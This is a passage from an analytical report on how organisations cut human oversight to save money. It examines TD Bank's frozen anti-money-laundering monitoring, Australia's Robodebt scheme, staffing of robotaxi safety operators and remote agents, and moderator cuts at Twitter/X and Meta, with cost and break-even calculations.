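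The bank also ran short of people to deal with the alerts it did get. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" the following year, part of the response from the head of the controls was to look for ways to make reviews less rigorous. (TD admitted the facts in its plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.)

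For much of this time, one employee handled thousands of requests a year to close suspicious accounts. Customers whom TD had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through the bank between 2018 and 2021. In 2020, the overstretched team that received warnings from branches told several branches to stop sending reports about certain customers. One of these customers was a network that laundered about $474 million through the bank. Some branch staff took the instruction to mean that TD was comfortable with the risk.

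TD blamed its old technology, with some justification. It stopped changing its scenarios during a software upgrade that was due to finish in October 2017 but took until December 2019, and stopped again while it replaced the system. But FinCEN found that the upgrade had too little money and too few staff. The bank turned down a request for more computer memory because of the cost.

TD was also warned repeatedly. Regulators fined it $37.5 million in 2013 over an earlier failure to report suspicious activity, and the OCC criticised its monitoring technology again in 2018. Internal auditors found faults in 2018 and 2020, as did outside consultants in 2018, 2019 and 2021. In 2021, one of TD's technology managers asked a colleague what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, and the colleague called it an "easy target". Like Northeast Utilities at Millstone, TD kept paying people to find problems without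 paying to fix them.

The flat budget better explains why TD left the gaps open for so long than why they arose. The bank had excluded most of these payments from monitoring by 2011, and the plea describes the budget limits only from 2014.

### Other banks spent more

TD Bank was far from its break-even point, with a profit of about $2.3 billion in 2023. It left about 2.3 billion transactions a year unmonitored, so spending an extra cent on each would have cost $23 million, or 1% of that profit. Processing the payments by hand would have cost far more than automating them with proper monitoring. TD's case shows that a company can cut monitoring even when its margins aren't thin, but one case can't show whether thin margins make such cuts more common.

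Competition doesn't explain the freeze well either. FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers". Those peers competed for the same customers, so if competition had forced banks to skimp on monitoring, they should have skimped too. In 2019, TD's managers discussed launderers who paid money into American accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. They discussed how other banks had introduced safeguards against this and how the launderers were turning to TD instead. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

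The cap on budgets looks more like an effort to please investors than a response to competition for customers. On earnings calls, managers of the parent company pointed out that expenses had been fairly stable and that revenue was growing faster than costs. Investors would probably have welcomed this just as much if TD had had no competitors. Competition for customers may still have played some part. TD advertised itself as "America's Most Convenient Bank", and it dropped proposals to deal with the Colombian withdrawals because they might harm the "customer experience" and would need more staff.

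### How Robodebt removed the officers

Australia's Department of Human Services had no investors or competitors. It paid benefits to people on low incomes, who reported their earnings every two weeks and received less when they earned more. It also compared these reports with the yearly income that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could mean that someone had been overpaid, or it could have an innocent explanation.

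The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined what happened when the department automated this work. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's account of the older system, in which officers checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer looked through the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required more detailed pay records from the employer.

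Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, replaced most of this work with a calculation called income averaging. The software took the income an employer had reported, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so it looks as if the person hid A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. If that income would have reduced the benefit by A$500 a fortnight, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500 over 13 fortnights, even though the person owes nothing.

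An officer with the pay records would have spotted this mistake quickly. Officers had sometimes used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the calculation wrong or the department would raise a debt against them, potentially with a 10% penalty. Some of the earnings were five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

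This reversal of the burden of proof moved the work of verification from the department to people who had less time and money and no power to demand records from an employer. The department also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most cases would end in averaging. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 76% of the people who had gone through the online system.

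### Savings that depended on not checking

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with Robodebt providing most of it. It planned to review 866,857 cases from the first three tax years Robodebt covered and save A$1.1 billion before costs, or about A$1,270 a case. At 20,000 files a year, the officers would have needed 43 years to review them all. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

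If the forecast had been right, the department might have been able to hire more officers instead, because a saving of A$1,270 would pay for several hours of an officer's time. But the forecast overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. Officers had also already reviewed the most promising files from those years, which had probably yielded most of the money. An hour spent on one of the remaining files would have recovered less, and some of the debts may have been too small to cover the cost of collecting them. The commission considered the removal of officers "critical to achieving the predicted savings". Robodebt met the break-even condition only if oversight cost almost nothing.

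The department also had an unusual reason not to look for errors, because a false Robodebt brought in money whenever the recipient paid it, and the payment looked like a saving. In the break-even condition, an error costs the operator something, even if the liability share is small. Until the courts intervened, more careful checking would have raised the department's costs and reduced its revenue. A shop that overcharges also gains until its customers notice and go elsewhere, but people on benefits had no other agency to go to, so the lack of competition probably made this case worse.

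Some of the human work returned because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. According to AAP, Australia's national news agency, the government set up Robodebt to save A$4.7 billion, more than it first forecast, partly because ministers had extended the scheme to more years. The commission's final estimates, which the prime minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, were that Robodebt saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

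The pressure to save came from ministers. The governing coalition had put budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities, and the minister for social services promised to be a "strong welfare cop". Under TD's budget cap, monitoring fell behind gradually as the bank grew, while Robodebt's planners left the checks out from the start because the forecast depended on omitting them. In both cases, leaders set the financial goal first, and the checking had to fit within it.

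### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal. Another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, during a 2017 investigation of Robodebt. The Ombudsman concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had, and ministers cited this for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

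People who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won because averaging couldn't prove what they had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised that averaging was unlawful, but its advice stayed in draft. The government gave way only in November 2019, after two recipients had sued it in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had concluded that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017.

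In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026) gives the amounts involved:

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful debts | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money recovered on those debts | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, 2021 | About A$112 million | People who had made repayments |
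| Second settlement, 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation | About 125,000 registered claimants |

The number of claimants comes from The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had already promised in 2020 to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their case, and an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers running the settlement expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, about 13 years after the first pilots.

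The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is almost exactly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. If the newspaper calculated it that way, the total overstates the government's loss, because refunding or cancelling these debts only gives up money the government was never entitled to.

### Penalties that come too late

TD Bank's combined penalties came to about $3.1 billion (Fortune, 2024), or about 16 months of the US bank's profit at its 2023 level. Spread over the nearly ten years covered by the plea, the penalties average about $315 million a year, so the bank would have had to save more than that each year for its savings to exceed them. Announcing the plea, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that the business case for compliance should now be clear (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering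 conspiracy*, 2024).

Before the penalty, freezing the monitoring budget could have looked profitable. Suppose a freeze saves a bank $50 million a year for ten years, and the bank must pay $3.1 billion at the end if regulators catch it. The freeze saves $500 million, so it is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 16%. If the bank also earns 8% a year on the savings, that threshold rises to 23%. TD's managers had less reason to expect a penalty that large, because the 2013 fine was only $37.5 million. A bank certain to receive another fine of that size ten years later would still have gained from a freeze that saved at least $4 million a year.

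Penalties against other banks didn't change TD's behaviour much. In February 2018, another US bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were too high. The officer in charge of TD's US controls told an internal committee that TD studied such cases and did its own testing. By then TD had effectively stopped testing too, and over the next five years it tested only one of its about 40 monitoring scenarios.

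The investigation did change TD's spending. The bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, before the government had announced any penalty. This suggests an earlier investigation would have done more good than a larger fine. But regulators depended heavily on what the bank told them. From 2017 to 2019, TD's managers told the OCC each year that new scenarios for high-risk customers were in development, but the bank never used them.

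Robodebt lost money even before the second settlement. Adding that settlement to the royal commission's estimate brings the cost to as much as A$1.52 billion, nearly four times the A$406 million the scheme saved. Such a loss deters governments less than it would companies, because taxpayers bear the cost, and the settlement came more than ten years after Cabinet had approved the scheme. The anti-corruption commission referred neither of the two officials for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. The royal commission's recommendation to document the assumptions behind any forecast of savings from compliance work may work sooner. A minister would then have a better chance of seeing, before approving such a scheme, that the savings depended on nobody checking the debts.

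Besides fining TD Bank, the OCC (2024) restricted its growth and added a measure to ensure it spent enough on repairing its controls. Like a nuclear regulator's refusal to let a reactor restart, a limit on growth costs the company money for as long as it lasts. It also affects the managers in charge at the time, which gives them a reason to fix the problem quickly and get the limit lifted.

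## Driverless cars and their human supervisors

Robodebt's planners took the officers out of the process from the start. Robotaxi companies usually remove people in stages. At first, each car carries an employee who can take over the driving. Later, the companies rely on remote assistance operators, who advise the car when it meets a situation it can't resolve. In July 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was about to take the employees out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, according to *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026).

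Oversight spending on driverless cars is largely wages, so whether a robotaxi costs less than a taxi with a driver depends heavily on how many cars share one supervisor.

### How many cars must share a supervisor

Suppose a taxi driver costs $25 an hour and a supervisor costs $30, including payroll taxes. A driverless car also needs sensors, computers and extra work at the depot, which add $10 an hour to the cost of an ordinary taxi if the equipment is cheap, or $23 if it is expensive. These figures are illustrative, and the table leaves out losses from crashes.

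| Cars per supervisor | Supervision per car-hour | Total with cheap equipment | Total with expensive equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $40.00 | $53.00 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $13.00 | $26.00 |
| 40 | $0.75 | $10.75 | $23.75 |

With one supervisor per car, the robotaxi would cost more than the $25 driver even if the equipment were free. With cheap equipment, it is far cheaper than a driver at 10 cars per supervisor, and going to 40 just adds a little profit. With expensive equipment, it loses a dollar an hour at 10 cars per supervisor and makes $1.25 at 40, so the staffing decides whether the service pays. The break-even number is

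cars per supervisor = supervisor's hourly cost / (driver's hourly cost − hourly equipment cost)

This comes to 2 cars with cheap equipment and 15 with expensive equipment.

The savings from assigning more cars to each supervisor shrink quickly. Going from 1 car to 10 saves $27 per car-hour, going from 10 to 40 saves $2.25, and going from 40 to 80 saves less than 38 cents. A company that already has 40 cars per supervisor has little to gain from raising that number, unless its margin is tiny or it is adding cars faster than it can hire and train supervisors.

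### Uber's second operator

Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, originally carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat alongside and used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note unusual events. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber gave both jobs to one person in September and October 2017. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for the driver to do, and that having one person per car allowed it to run more test cars.

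On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering, which the NTSB thought would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

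The second operator's official job was to take notes, but the NTSB also considered that person a safeguard. Someone in the passenger seat might spot a hazard, and would also remind the driver to pay attention. The driver probably would not have streamed a show for the whole trip with a colleague in the next seat. A manager who looked only at the two job descriptions would have missed this benefit. Merging the jobs also gave the remaining operator more to do, including using the tablet, which required looking away from the road.

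Uber could have made up for some of this by checking on its operators. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator in the Tempe crash. Watching ten minutes of video of each of Uber's 254 Tempe operators every week would have taken about 42 hours, roughly one full-time job.

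People are poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber's operator, for example, had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. The checkers Bastani and Cachon describe face the same difficulty because they review output that is almost always right.

The operator was also almost the only safeguard left. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber's software did not brake hard for one second after detecting an emergency. If a crash was unavoidable by then, it still did not brake hard, even to reduce the impact.

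The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency had contributed, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB's chairman said Uber's organisation "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

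There had been earlier warnings. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but one car hit a post in a bicycle lane.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after Herzberg's death. When it resumed nine months later, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and set up a separate safety department. In late 2019, it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

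Uber removed the second operator from its test cars to put more cars on the road, since halving the crew let the same staff run up to twice as many. The test programme had only ever given free rides, and it stopped those in November 2017, so thin margins can't explain the decision. The decision supports the claim that firms cut oversight before other things, and it is the kind of cut that race models predict. But the NTSB didn't examine whether pressure from rivals influenced Uber, so competition is only a plausible cause.

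### About 70 agents for more than 3,000 cars

Remote assistance operators don't need to watch the road constantly as Uber's operators did. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares their work at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to that of a dispatcher advising a human driver. At Waymo, the car's software sends a request when something is unclear, such as how to get around an obstacle. An available agent replies, usually within seconds, then waits for a request from another car. The software keeps control of the car throughout and can reject the advice.

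In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty at any given time, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey. About half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in the Philippines. Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles at that date, which gives

3,000 vehicles / 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent

The number of cars in service per agent was probably lower, since some cars are always charging or parked. Some of the 70 agents only answer simple questions, such as whether a car is clean, while a team based in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

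Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so it had less than 1.8 minutes of agent time per trip. If each request took 20 seconds, agents could handle at most about five per trip.

If every agent cost $30 an hour, as in the example, remote assistance would cost about 88 cents a trip, and doubling the staff would add another 88 cents. Remote assistance alone is therefore unlikely to decide whether Waymo breaks even, although the company also pays for mechanics, cleaners and other support staff. Philippine wages probably make the real cost lower. If an agent there costs $8 an hour, one agent for every 10 cars costs about as much per car as one $30 agent for every 40. The savings from hiring overseas can pay for more oversight or simply lower the company's costs.

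Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had fewer cars per agent. In 2023, it said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times reported that year that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per car, a figure that counted operations staff much more broadly. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that reducing this further wouldn't save much money. On those figures, Cruise's assistants would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

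Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. In January 2026, it began giving some rides without one. Tesla's March 2026 letter to Markey describes its remote operators but doesn't mention onboard monitors or how many cars still carried them. In the example, a car with its own monitor can't compete with a taxi on cost, however few remote operators Tesla needs. Tesla therefore has a much stronger financial reason to remove its remaining monitors than Waymo has to assign more cars to each agent.

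### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in to help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March 2026.

The report also criticises Waymo's use of overseas staff, partly because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo's typical one-way latency was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car going 45 miles an hour travels less than seven feet in the extra tenth of a second. Since an agent takes seconds to read and answer a request, the difference probably matters little as long as the agent only gives advice.

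Latency matters much more if someone drives the car remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets remote operators drive at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, but it gave Markey's office no latency figures. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and says it has never used the tool outside training.

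Markey's office also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in local American road rules, retrains all agents every six months and tests them for each type of request. It also said in its letter that TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, checked the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it met the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

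All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The senator's report doesn't make clear where the agent worked or whether latency played a part.

The incident shows a limit to the companies' safeguard. A car can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist if its sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it couldn't settle itself. The agent's accuracy matters a great deal on such questions, even though the agent never drives the car.

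### What the crash figures can show

Waymo's best evidence that it oversees its cars well enough is its crash record. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that over 271 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Waymo says this is an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,026. For serious crashes, the reported reduction was 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

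Waymo calculated those figures, but an independent study also found a large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, counted only crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

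Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). With this much variation, Waymo's record in one city may not predict its record in the next, which matters because the company is expanding quickly.

Waymo's safety record has held up as its fleet has grown. It reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over its first 127 million miles, and 94% fewer serious or fatal ones over 220 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). If cuts to oversight had been causing many serious crashes, these figures should have worsened. However, they are cumulative, so years of good results could hide a recent decline in safety.

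More basically, crash figures can't show whether Waymo employs enough remote agents, because the agents aren't there to prevent collisions. Waymo told Markey that the car's own software handles emergency braking and swerving. A shortage of agents would more likely lead to cars stuck in traffic, or to hurried mistakes like the one with the school bus, which needn't end in a crash. Waymo's cars could therefore be far safer than human drivers even while its agents were overworked. As the company expands, its cars keep running into situations they have no scripted response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

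### Better software or busier agents

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. If it still had 70 agents on duty then, each would have about 286 cars instead of 43. As with railroads that replace track inspectors with machines, this could mean less oversight or less need for it. An agent's workload depends on more than the number of cars:

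share of time agents are busy = miles driven × requests per mile × time per request / agent hours

Suppose the fleet grows from 3,000 cars to 20,000 and each car drives as far as before. If better software cuts requests per mile by 85%, 70 agents will be about as busy as they were with 3,000 cars. If requests per mile fall by only half, the agents will have more than three times as much work, so cars will wait longer or agents will rush. Both cases have 286 cars per agent, and requests per mile is the undisclosed figure that would best distinguish them.

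Waymo says improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that it will adjust staffing as this continues. That is plausible, because engineers can use the requests to find out what the software handles badly. Motional says about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by March 2026. Its software has probably improved at getting around obstacles, but a change in the mix of requests doesn't show how much the total fell.

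Even requests per mile could mislead, because a company can lower the figure by letting its software proceed with less confidence. The agents would then look less necessary. Data on how often an agent's answer changes what the car does, which Markey also asked for, would help. If requests fall mainly because the software sends fewer needless ones, a larger share of the remaining answers should change the car's plan.

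Data on waiting times would help too. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, which could mean that most requests are only precautions or that agents often reply too late to be useful. Companies already collect some of the relevant data. Zoox, for example, told Markey that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are, and brings in more staff or offers fewer robotaxis when necessary.

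Waymo kept the figures secret on the grounds that rivals could use them to learn about its engineering progress and expansion plans. Competition may therefore lead companies to hide how much oversight they provide, even if it doesn't lead them to provide less. Passengers can't choose a company with enough agents if they can't compare staffing, which weakens one way competition could improve safety. If regulators required every company to publish the same figures, no company would have to reveal its own while its rivals kept theirs secret.

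## Moderator layoffs at Twitter, Meta and TikTok

Robotaxi companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms, including social media companies, to report how many people moderate their content. An Australian regulator also obtained detailed staffing figures from Twitter, which allow a comparison between cuts in oversight and cuts in the rest of the company.

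Software on these platforms chooses which posts people see and removes many that break the rules. Trust and safety teams find and act on harmful content and accounts, maintain the software, correct its mistakes and handle cases it can't resolve. Twitter, Meta and TikTok have all cut these teams since 2022. Twitter was losing money, but Meta was one of the most profitable companies in the world.

### Which jobs Twitter cut

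Elon Musk bought Twitter, since renamed X, in October 2022. Its workforce then fell from 8,000 to 1,500, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which demanded to know how the company was tackling online hate. In January 2024, the regulator published the company's answers, which included these staff numbers:

| | Before the takeover | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
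| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All company employees | 8,000 | 1,500 | −81% |

Twitter's trust and safety team lost a much smaller share of its staff than the company as a whole, including in the first mass layoff in November 2022. Yoel Roth, who ran the team at the time, said it lost about 15% of its staff in that layoff while the company lost about half. These figures are evidence against the claim that firms cut oversight first.

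However, most trust and safety workers were contractors, and the company-wide total covers only employees. X cut its employed moderators by about half and its safety engineers at the same rate as its employees overall. Without those engineers, contract moderators can still remove posts, but the filters that select posts for review get worse as abusers learn to evade them. X therefore mostly kept its moderators, whose absence users would have noticed at once, and cut maintenance, where neglect takes longer to show.

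By its own account, Twitter also took 20% longer to respond to reports about tweets than before the takeover, and 75% longer to respond to reports about direct messages. eSafety received more complaints about online hate on Twitter than on any other platform in the year before it demanded answers from the company.

### Hate speech after the takeover

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey et al., 2025) measured hate speech on X from January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers collected English-language posts containing terms common in hate speech, then used software to discard the harmless ones. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after Musk's purchase than in the months before it, and likes on hateful posts doubled. An earlier peer-reviewed study by the same group (2023) also found a sharp rise in hate speech around the takeover.

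The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also found that derogatory terms for gay men had become 58% more common and those for transgender people 62% more common, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. But Musk said in late 2022 that people were seeing less hate speech. The academic studies counted posts and likes instead of views, so they don't rule out his claim.

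It's hard to say how much of the increase the layoffs caused. The increase began just before the purchase, and Hickey and colleagues don't attribute it to any particular policy. Musk also announced a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts in November 2022. People who wanted to post slurs may have felt welcome under the new owner, regardless of how many moderators were left.

### What the lost advertising cost X

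Companies don't want their advertisements next to abuse, which gives a platform a financial reason to moderate. In July 2023, Musk said Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about 50%. Twitter earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, so a 50% fall from that level would cost it more than $2 billion a year.

Twitter, now called X, had cut 1,213 trust and safety jobs. If each job cost $100,000 a year, the company saved about $120 million a year. The cuts would have lost it money overall if they caused as little as 6% of the fall in advertising revenue. It is uncertain whether they did, because advertisers had other reasons to leave. Some paused their spending within weeks of Elon Musk's takeover, before moderation could have deteriorated much, and several large ones left in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post.

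X responded partly by suing its critics. In August 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, claiming that the group had cost it "tens of millions of dollars" by driving advertisers away. A court dismissed the case in March 2024, as APC notes. In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, which closed its brand-safety initiative within days. Advertisers can therefore punish a platform for careless moderation, but a platform can also use lawsuits to make it harder for them to organise or for researchers to inform them.

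X announced in January 2024 that it would hire 100 moderators in Texas. Its chief executive was about to testify to the US Senate about child safety, so pressure from Congress probably influenced the decision more than pressure from advertisers did.

### Debt, ideology or competition

Of the three companies, only Twitter was clearly losing money. It lost $221 million in 2021 on revenue of about $5.1 billion. Musk's purchase then added about $13 billion of debt, with interest of more than $1 billion a year. The debt explains why Twitter had to cut costs quickly, which fits the claim that thin margins lead to cuts. But the estimated $120 million saving from trust and safety would have covered only about a tenth of the interest.

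Ideology explains the changes in what moderators did better than cost-cutting does. Musk wanted fewer restrictions on speech, and letting banned users back saved almost no money. A platform with fewer rules needs fewer people to enforce them, so X may have cut some jobs because it no longer wanted the work done.

Competition is the least convincing of the three explanations, because the purchase changed Twitter's owner and debt but left it with the same rivals. Meta launched Threads, its closest imitation of Twitter, in July 2023, after the cuts in the table.

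### Meta hands moderation to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would gradually move moderation on Facebook and Instagram to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside reviewers from firms such as Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). In an early test, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta said the new systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before.

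There is a good case for this change even if it also saves money, because reviewing graphic content is repetitive and distressing work that Meta has often outsourced to poorly paid people. As with the freight railroads' track inspections, replacing people needn't mean less oversight. Meta promised to use the new systems only once they had consistently outperformed its existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts.

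Meta had said the change would take "the next few years", but by June, AI had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta planned for it to handle 90% by the end of the year for certain types of content, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Some coverage, such as Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), reported this as 90% of staff. But the target is a share of review work, and the remaining tenth may need more than a tenth of the staff because it contains the hardest cases.

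Meta had also laid off about 8,000 employees in May, roughly 10% of its workforce, including people on the integrity teams that handle harmful content. Outside contractors were likely to suffer most of the job losses from automated moderation at first, because Meta could choose not to renew their firms' contracts. That makes moderation easier to cut than work done by Meta's own staff, regardless of how much managers value it.

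In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation was down to "skeleton teams". Summaries of their accounts differ on the size of the cuts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs had reduced some groups by half or two-thirds. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes that some teams kept half or two-thirds of their staff. A team of 30 would have 10 to 15 people left by the first account and 15 to 20 by the second.

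On either account, these teams shrank far more than Meta as a whole. But the employees were describing the worst-hit groups, and Meta considered cuts of up to 60% in other teams too. Their accounts suggest that Meta cut moderation heavily, but don't show that it cut moderation first.

Employees also said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and took down legitimate posts. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that users who lost their accounts by mistake often had to appeal to another AI, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to keep people in charge of such appeals. Repro Uncensored, a monitoring group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. Some of the increase may be because more people knew where to report a takedown.

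### Testing Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 900 posts correctly and 100 wrongly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated a similar error rate, about one in ten, across all of the company's removals. On the most natural reading of Meta's claim, the AI would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly.

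This doesn't show how many violations the AI misses. If the AI caught 990 violating posts, that would be 99% of them if the platform contained 1,000, but only about a third if it contained 3,000.

An average can also improve while results get worse for some users. Suppose human moderators make 80 mistakes in major languages and 20 in smaller ones, while AI makes 60 and 27. AI then makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more in the smaller languages, so Meta's claim and its employees' complaints could both be true.

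The answer also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions, so a test that uses similar decisions as its answer key would mark the AI correct when it repeats human errors. Changing how content is labelled can also change the results substantially. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how often people viewing Instagram saw nudity and sexual activity rose by about half, apparently because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and labelled its samples.

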